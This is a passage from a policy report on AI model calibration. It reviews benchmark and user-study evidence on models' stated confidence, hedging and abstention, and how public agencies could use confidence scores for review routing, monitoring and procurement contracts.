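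Their argument shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but they did not test whether different benchmarks would lead to different models. Damani and colleagues tested a closely related idea, that changing the training reward changes how a model reports its confidence. They kept the usual one point for a right answer but subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence.

Squared error gives a model the lowest expected loss when it states the true probability that its answer is right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 60%, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it states 95%, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36.

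Under the scoring rule Damani and colleagues used, a model scores highest on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average if the model reports *p* as its confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. Some other scoring rules can favor the deliberately wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have scored −0.19 on average, which is less than zero.

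They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which lacked some of the necessary information in two thirds of cases. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
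| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on new tasks. The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on the familiar task and reduced accuracy very little. But on new tasks, the average calibration gap was still 21 points. An agency's questions are likely to be new to a model in this sense, so a calibration figure from a vendor's own test may greatly overstate how well calibrated the model will be on the agency's work. The experiment dates from July 2025 and used a small model, so its exact numbers are a poor guide to current products.

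### How well models did in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a broad test of stated confidence in July 2026. They asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Someone who guessed at random and gave 25% every time would get a Brier score of 0.19.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
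| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One person with internet access | 71% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The best models were about as well calibrated as the one person who took the test, but five of the 15 had worse Brier scores than the random guesser. Flash-Lite came last, although it was newer than several models that beat it. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a cheaper model is as well calibrated as a larger one from the same company. The questions were deliberately unusual, such as what the fifth word is in a chapter of a Harry Potter book. All three vendors have since released newer models.

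A newer model was much worse at predicting its own success on a harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After removing 13 unsuitable problems, they compared its forecasts of August 12, 2026 with its results by September 1. It had given itself an average chance of 62% but solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10%.

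The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.71, but that figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes. Part of the overconfidence may come from selection, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick ones where it overestimated its chances. Forecasting success on unsolved mathematics is also very different from judging an answer about food benefits.

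Results on abstention are more mixed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields that include health and law. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining costs nothing. The company's results at the start of November 2026 imply roughly these numbers for two leading models, after rounding:

| Of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
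|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 10 | 37 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Net score if a wrong answer cost 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Gemini but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. An office that checks every answer might prefer Fable, and one that can check only a few should probably prefer Gemini. Fable might decline more often if its instructions described the penalty.

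Buyers can easily misread the "hallucination rate" on this benchmark. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not get a question right. Fable's rate is about 69% (22 out of 32), but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

Progress over the past year came partly from models knowing more. In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results showed Fable 5.1 with 67% accuracy on the original version of the test and a net score that implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. Fable knew far more than GPT-5 but was only slightly more likely to decline to answer when it did not know. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% on the newer version shows that a model can know a lot and also decline to answer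 when it does not know.

An upgrade can make a model decline to answer less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score barely changed. A hospital that tracked only the net score would not notice that its staff now had more errors to catch.

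OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had reported mistakes. It does not show whether Astra flags the errors it still makes. None of these results come from an organization's own case files, so a buyer would still need to test the model on its own cases to learn how far to trust the model's stated confidence.

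### Errors that confidence cannot catch

A model estimates its confidence from the question and information it received, so it may be confident and wrong when those are faulty. If a clerk enters an applicant's monthly income as $2,100 instead of $1,200, the model can apply the benefit rule correctly and report 99% confidence in its answer. Asking it the same question ten times would produce the same answer. The model could detect the mistake only if it also had something to compare the figure with, such as a payslip.

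Outdated rules cause a similar problem. The model in Khaitan and colleagues' study described five problems as unsolved although other mathematicians had already published solutions. According to Anthropic, the training data for Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, so the model would not know about a benefit limit that changed in July unless it could look it up. Testing its calibration on claims from before the change would not reveal the problem either, because the old limit was correct for those claims.

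A model's stated confidence also misleads when the question is wrong. Two of the geometry problems left out a necessary condition, and the model solved them as written but not as the mathematicians who first posed them had intended. Three others had no clear true-or-false answer, yet the model had estimated at least a 50% chance of settling each. In Robodebt, the department asked what a person's income would be if they had earned it evenly over the year. A model could have answered that question with 100% confidence and correct arithmetic every time, and the debts would still have been unlawful.

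Omissions were the most common fault in Ontario's test of AI scribes. They are also hard to flag, because a scribe can attach low confidence only to a sentence it has written. To find a missing detail, someone would have to compare the note with the recording.

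## Experiments on how people respond to stated uncertainty

A chatbot's stated confidence, even if accurate, may not help a reader who misunderstands it, ignores it or cannot act on it. Participants in studies of this problem are mostly members of the public, who read a chatbot's answers with or without hedges, labels or percentages. Some experiments measure whether people's own answers improve, while others record only their opinions of the chatbot, which are weaker evidence of what they would do at work.

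### "I'm not sure, but"

For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from an AI search engine, four right and four wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like." In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like." People in all four groups could search the internet.

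| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% (without seeing its answer) | 74% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges seemed to help less, and their effect could be due to chance. But people with no AI did at least as well as any other group. The AI was right only half the time, and it discouraged people from looking further. Without it, 93% searched the internet themselves for a typical question, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

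Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges therefore helped by making people more careful, rather than by identifying which answers to doubt. People in the first-person group searched the internet more often when an answer was hedged than when it was not (34% against 23%). They also seemed to catch more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge.

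Random hedges also have a cost, which depends on how good the system is. Within the first-person group, a hedge changed people's accuracy as follows:

| | Answer without a hedge | Answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 92% | 89% |
| AI was wrong | 44% | 52% |

A hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held for other systems, random hedging would stop helping once a system was right about 74% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, it would lower people's accuracy on the hedged answers by about 2 points, because nearly all the hedges would fall on right answers. The figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise. Still, hedges that track errors are clearly more important for a good system than for the poor one in this experiment.

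### Reading confidence into an explanation

Most chatbots explain their answers without saying how confident they are, so readers have to guess. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people guess. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

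People given ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (mini version) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

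People were also overconfident about the first two models. Their estimates of GPT-3.5's accuracy differed from its real accuracy by an average of 26 points, compared with 10 points for the model's own confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. An agency that asks its vendor for longer explanations could therefore lead its staff to trust the AI more without helping them catch its mistakes.

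For the last column, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." They then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's judgments of those cases were clearly better. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cutoffs between the three levels that gave the best results. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, the GPT-3.5 figure was 0.65 instead of 0.69.

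In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their judgment but did not make their choices more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

Hedges helped participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment even though they carried no information. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw informative hedges and did not benefit. The experiments differ in many ways, but much of the gap could be explained by the fact that Kim and colleagues' participants could look up the answer, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge. A warning probably helps most when the reader has another source to consult.

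### The same words, different readers

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's." They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's," although a designer could easily treat these two phrases as interchangeable.

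The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's," and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

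Separately, Rathi and colleagues prompted models to answer exam questions and include a phrase expressing their level of certainty, then counted how many of the most confident answers were wrong.

| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Estimated chance that a confident answer is wrong and a person relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
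| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, the estimate was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, than in English, where about 4% did. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers. The bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is so common in Japanese that it is a weak sign of real doubt. The comparison is convincing because the same people read both languages. An agency that serves the public in several languages cannot assume that a translated warning works as well as the original.

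Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain answer with no hedge, such as "The answer is...", even more than on one with confident wording. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may choose their phrases better, but that would not change how readers interpret those phrases.

### Labels, percentages and sources

The largest of these experiments found small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the design used wrong answers, some of them dangerous. For example, the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

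Some participants saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five additions:

- a label reading high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons of the sources;
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording.

People had at least 30 seconds to study the screenshot but could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. High-confidence signals raised ratings by about as much, from 3.62 to 3.77, even though the researchers had attached them to right and wrong answers alike, so the signals carried no information about accuracy.

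Simple confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the gap was small, and many of the ratings did not differ from those of people who saw no confidence signal. The signals also seemed to matter less for the medical question, though people in a related survey most wanted to know how uncertain a chatbot was on medical topics.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about half a point on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong, and the differences between formats disappeared. Trust fell most among participants who had seen a wrong answer presented with high confidence, who had probably started with more trust to lose.

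Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about what such signals mean. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Eight interviews are too few to show how common this reading is, but a worker who shared it would check wrong answers least when the model gave them with high confidence.

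Warren and colleagues' results are compatible with the earlier finding that first-person hedges reduce overreliance. Their participants looked at one screenshot and made no decision, so they had little reason to study a label or look anything up. But the later work does change how much benefit to expect from adding a hedge. The 2024 benefit came from an experiment in which the system was wrong half the time and readers could search for a better answer. Since then, researchers have found that readers interpret the same signal differently, that its strength varies by language, and that a label on its own hardly changes what people think of an answer.

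### What people check in ordinary use

People say they check chatbots' answers fairly often. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

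In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify how users replied to chatbots in two large collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025. Of about 369,000 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned it. Some of these replies asked for evidence or confirmation, which Biswas and Lin call checking, while others disputed the answer or offered a correction, which they call challenging.

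Hedges made little difference to these reactions. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users checked it about 10% more often relative to accepting it, and challenged it about 4% more often. The link was clearer in requests for technical help, where users who saw a hedge were more likely to ask a question and less likely to object. A person fixing a computer can try the advice and report back, which may make asking a question more useful.

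Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. These conversations were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing tasks. An organization that looks only at its average rate of checking could therefore miss that some kinds of work are hardly checked at all.

These records show correlations but can't establish what causes people to check, since models may hedge more on questions that people would have doubted anyway. They also leave out clicks on sources and searches in another window, so a user who looked up an answer and moved on would count as having accepted it. The 28.7% therefore measures only how often people question the chatbot in the conversation, and the real rate of checking may be higher.

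### Sources as an aid to checking

Readers can use a confidence score to judge how much to doubt an answer, and a source to find out why it is wrong. If a chatbot applies last year's benefit limit with 99% confidence, a reader who follows a link to the rule may see that the limit is out of date. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers and supported their reliance on right ones, but explanations increased reliance on both. Highlighting the doubtful words in an answer reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

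Sources help only if people open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title seemed to agree with it. A reader who reads only the title can be fooled by a reference that does not exist, like those in Deloitte's report, or by a real one that does not support the claim.

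Chatbots also often mention evidence without providing it. Biswas and Lin found that 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, while 1.3% included a web address. Their detection method probably overcounted the appeals to authority, and some links may have disappeared when people exported the conversations. After correcting for the overcount, they still estimate about 16 appeals for every link. A caseworker may find "according to official guidance" as reassuring as a citation, even though it gives them no source to open.

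Unlike sources, confidence signals take almost no time to read. Someone with an hour to check 40 answers cannot study the sources for all of them, but an accurate signal would show which answers to check first. People in Warren and colleagues' experiment rated the version that combined source icons with confident or doubtful wording highest for useful information. Those ratings measured what people liked, and nobody in the experiment had to find an error.

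### Side effects of hedging

Hedges lead people to reject some correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge on a correct answer cut people's accuracy from 95% to 83%, a larger drop than the first-person hedge caused. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

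Better calibration alone would not prevent this, because models are only moderately good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model with typical ability would have to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the model hedged the answers it would otherwise discard, about 62 of every 100 answers would carry a hedge, and 39 of those would be right. A worker who checked every hedged answer would usually find nothing wrong and might reasonably start skipping the checks.

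Nobody knows how quickly that would happen. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on risk notices for health chatbots, showed people a notice only once and lists the effect of repeated exposure as an open question. The Japanese results suggest that readers learn to discount hedges they see all the time, but those readers grew up with the habit rather than acquiring it from a chatbot.

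Users may also prefer a system that sounds confident. People who saw first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' search engine rated their willingness to use it again at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the version without hedges. One complained that it was "very non-committal." A vendor that adds honest hedges could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may already push models toward sounding confident, since developers reward answers that people like, and people tend to like long, detailed ones.

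A chatbot that asks clarifying questions when it is uncertain can lead users to check its answers less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement in the instructions. They were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of the task that the chatbot had asked about. Their general trust in the chatbot did not change, so a trust survey would not have detected the reduced checking.

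Microsoft's design guidance lists first-person hedges as one way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

### From volunteers to staff

None of these experiments tested trained staff doing their own jobs. The closest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it. These were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about experienced benefits officers. The Los Angeles caseworkers did have experience, but their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy were still almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They saw no confidence signals, so good signals might have helped them.

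Unlike most of the volunteers, staff can usually consult the rules, the case file or a colleague when an answer looks doubtful. In that respect they resemble the people who could search the internet, so hedges may help them more than Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest.

Time pressure and procedure could cancel that advantage. Rathi and colleagues' volunteers could say they would look up an answer without having to do it. Every lookup takes time from a caseworker with clients waiting, and one who must justify each override in writing has a further reason to let a doubtful answer through. But staff who are answerable for mistakes may check more than volunteers who will never hear about the case again. The experiments cannot show which of these pressures would be stronger.

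A procedure could also make some of the results from laypeople irrelevant. If the rules require a second person to review every output below 70% confidence, it hardly matters whether the caseworker thinks 70% means a chance of being right or a share of the text. But if each worker decides how to respond, the differences in interpretation that Warren and colleagues found among eight young chatbot users could lead to differences in how an office treats its clients.

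Confidence signals stopped mattering once the volunteers knew whether the chatbot was right, which they learned within minutes. An official who refuses a claim on a system's advice may never learn whether the advice was right, so the first impression could last for years.

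## How an organization could act on uncertainty signals

An organization can send every output below a chosen confidence level to a reviewer, so that workers don't each have to decide what "70% confident" means. It can also track the model's confidence from month to month to notice when something changes, and require the vendor by contract to supply the confidence scores.

### Sending doubtful outputs to a reviewer

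Suppose a benefits agency runs 10,000 claims through a model. The model gives high confidence to 8,000 outputs, of which 160 (2%) are wrong, and low confidence to the other 2,000, of which 700 (35%) are wrong. Reviewers check only the low-confidence outputs and catch 80% of the errors, so they correct 560 and miss 140. Together with the 160 high-confidence errors, that leaves 300 of the original 860 errors.

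If the reviewers had checked 2,000 outputs at random, they would have caught 138 of the approximately 172 errors in that sample, leaving 722 errors across all the outputs. To reduce the total to 300 by random checking, they would have had to check about 8,100 outputs.

Tests of real models have produced similar figures. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident about, the error rate was 2.6%, so the least confident fifth contained nearly three quarters of the errors. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in company filings. It handled 258 of 310 filings without a reviewer and got five of those wrong. The system did not pass a stricter statistical test that its developers had set for certifying it.

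For years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a model to code workplace injuries and has referred cases to people when the model's confidence is low. The bureau receives more than 200,000 injury descriptions a year and codes each one for details such as the worker's occupation and the injured body part. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Alexander Measure, an economist at the bureau, explains how it chose the confidence cutoff. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases. For each possible cutoff, the bureau combined the model's codes above the cutoff with human codes for the rest, then compared the result with the experts' codes. The model alone got 74% of occupation codes right, compared with 68% for the usual human process.

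The Bureau of Labor Statistics first used the model only to review human work (Oh 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). The model assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014, 90% in 2019 and 65% in 2020, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The bureau gives no reason for the drop. People had to assign 35% of the codes in 2020, up from 10% in 2019, so an agency that hires just enough reviewers for a normal year may not have enough the following year.

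Germany's breast cancer screening program has tested a related method on patients. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system that tags an exam "normal" when it is confident that nothing is wrong. If it is confident that something is wrong and the radiologist disagrees, it shows an alert. It leaves uncertain exams to the radiologists. Among about 462,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the system and 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system. Radiologists also read every exam, so the study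 is weaker evidence for skipping review of confident outputs.

The benefits agency's result depends heavily on its reviewers. If they caught only 40% of the low-confidence errors, 580 errors would remain instead of 300. If they also wrongly changed 5% of the 1,300 correct outputs in that group, they would add 65 errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends counting four outcomes: errors that reviewers correct, errors they accept, correct outputs they change needlessly, and unclear cases they pass on. Reviewers do not know which errors they have missed, so someone else has to recheck a sample of their work.

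The right cutoff also depends on how the organization sets up the model. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. All eight were between 68% and 70% accurate. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer would have referred 41% of answers under one setup and 0.9% under another.

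The 0.9% came from a setup in which the model reasoned in writing before answering. Removing the few flagged answers barely changed accuracy, which was 68.5% for all answers and 68.7% for the rest. The scoring method may have read the score from a word in the reasoning instead of from the final answer. An office could easily make the same mistake and conclude that its model was almost never uncertain. It therefore needs to test any cutoff on its own setup, even one that worked well elsewhere. The 37 British and EU documents that Yorke analyzed leave important choices about measures and thresholds to vendors and public bodies.

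### When the errors look confident

Now suppose the agency's claims differ from the cases the model learned from. Half of the 700 low-confidence errors move into the high-confidence group, and 350 correct outputs move into the low-confidence group.

| | As expected | When local cases differ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 8,000 high-confidence outputs | 160 | 510 |
| Errors among 2,000 low-confidence outputs | 700 | 350 |
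| Errors that reviewers catch | 560 | 280 |
| Errors that remain | 300 | 580 |
| Errors in a random check of 300 high-confidence outputs | About 6 | About 19 |

A dashboard showing the model's average confidence and the number of outputs sent to review would look the same in both cases. Reviewers would correct half as many errors as before, but a manager could take that to mean the model had improved.

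If the agency investigated whenever the random check found 12 or more errors among the 300 outputs, it would catch this change about 97% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. The check adds 15% to the reviewers' workload of 2,000 outputs. A confidence signal reduces the evaluation capacity an organization needs, but someone still has to choose the sample and establish the right answers.

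Confidence can be much less reliable than in this example. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that classify satellite images and added simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models stayed so confident that a referral rule would have let nearly every answer through. Temperature scaling did not solve the problem. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

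A similar failure can affect just one type of work. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model that labeled texts for empathy assigned at least 90% confidence to 78% of its labels, but only 38% of those labels were right. On most of the study's 18 tasks, the model's confidence was still useful for ranking answers. An agency should therefore include enough housing, disability and childcare claims in its random check to judge each type separately.

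A check of 300 cases is far too small to catch rare errors. In the German study, the AI tagged about 155,000 exams in the AI group as normal, and radiologists who disagreed with the tag found 20 cancers among them. A random sample of 300 of those exams would almost certainly have included none of those cancers.

### Following confidence over time

An organization can use a calibrated model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy without knowing the right answers. If the agency's model states 98% confidence for 8,000 outputs and 65% for 2,000, its expected accuracy is 91.4%. If the split the next month is 6,000 and 4,000, the estimate falls to 84.8%. The agency would know within weeks that its claims had become harder for the model, whereas appeals might take months to reveal the problem.

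Early warning is most useful when the right answers arrive late, as they do with fraud. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this wait a "blind period" and uses about 590,000 transactions to test what an organization could detect during it. A combination of warning signs detected every simulated change in what the transactions looked like, but it missed changes in which of them were fraudulent when they looked the same as before.

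Benefits agencies face the second kind of change whenever a rule changes and the model still applies the old one. Solozobov warns that performance estimates based on the model's confidence are usually too high after this kind of change.

Researchers are trying to make such estimates more reliable. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool, tested mainly on medical images, that corrects confidence separately for each category, so a change in the mix of cases distorts the estimate less. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for gradual change that also measures how uncertain its own estimate is and, when the uncertainty gets too high, selects a few cases for people to label.

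An agency with few experts could apply the same idea by checking 300 of the model's confident outputs in a normal month and more when the model's confidence rises or falls sharply. It should also check more after the vendor updates the model, even if confidence rises, because the new version may be more accurate or just more overconfident.

### What to put in the contract

Buyers need a contract that gives them the system's confidence scores and lets them test whether those scores are reliable. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) argues that public bodies too often let vendors decide how staff will interact with an AI system. It lists requirements that public bodies should specify, covering explanations, human control, users' skills and workload, record-keeping, and how the system may change over time. The human control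 requirements include "escalation paths for uncertainty," which set out what happens to a case when the system's output is uncertain.

They also describe three kinds of clause that could turn these aims into something a buyer can enforce. For uncertainty, an agency might write:

- a mandatory requirement that the product attach a confidence score to every output and store it with the model version;
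- a criterion for comparing bids, such as the number of errors among the 80% of outputs each product is most confident about, measured on the agency's own cases;
- a condition for accepting the product, such as a trial in which staff enter claims with missing or contradictory information and confirm that the doubtful ones reach a reviewer.

The second clause counts confident errors because even a perfectly calibrated model may be bad at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also points out.

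A vendor could meet a limit on confident errors by marking almost every output as doubtful, which would leave the work to the agency's staff. The contract could prevent this by also setting a minimum share of confident outputs, such as 75%. It should specify which cases count toward accuracy, because excluding some can raise the figure without changing any answers. When Yorke dropped the questions on which the eight setups disagreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%.

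US federal agencies already have some of the necessary contract terms. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires contracts to let agencies monitor an AI system regularly, and requires vendors to give agencies the access and time to test it independently. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. The memorandum does not mention confidence scores, but an agency could write standards that cover confident errors.

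M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. Many AI features added in software updates may therefore fall outside these terms.

*Your role as a procurement officer*, part of a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, says purchasing staff usually have the most control over how an agency scores bids. It says they can also arrange pilots and bring in experts at the right time. They would not need to understand calibration themselves, but they would have to involve someone who does before the agency publishes its requirements. According to the guide, some of its suggestions may "feel wildly impossible" in a particular office.

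Central purchasing could help a small public office get confidence scores from its AI vendors. In *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts, the Open Contracting Partnership found that central technology agencies increasingly negotiate AI contracts for whole governments. A vendor that would ignore a small town's request for confidence scores might agree to the same request from a national buyer. But a national contract would not cover AI that agencies get outside the purchasing process.

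These contract terms are still proposals when applied to uncertainty. Abbasi and colleagues left testing their clauses to future work, and neither M-25-22 nor the guide gives evidence that agencies with such terms make fewer errors.

### Obstacles

Many products do not show the model's confidence, and policies such as Ontario's AI Directive do not guarantee that buyers will get it. If a vendor refuses to provide a confidence score, a buyer may be able to ask the model for one or compare its answers to the same question, but both methods miss some confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions and assumed that people could review 10% to 30% of the answers. For models that committed too readily to an answer, a detector that read the model's internal activity caught more errors than any method based on its output. A buyer can build such a detector for a model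 with downloadable weights, but many organizations lack the technical staff to do so.

Some products decline to answer when confidence is low instead of showing a confidence score, which is a poor substitute. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence held up when the penalties for wrong answers rose, but that the models failed to abstain when that confidence suggested they should. An agency that sees the score can set a cutoff based on the consequences of its own errors.

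Vendors also have little to gain from admitting doubt. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that when food labeling was voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to disclose and others often did not. Mandatory labels made the bad features visible and changed what people bought. Requiring every bidder to report its confident errors on the buyer's test cases could have the same effect, because a vendor with a well-calibrated product would then have an advantage. Kuehnert and colleagues asked interviewees about a milder incentive, badges for vendors that fill in their FactSheets well, but a badge for complete answers would not show that a product's confidence was reliable.

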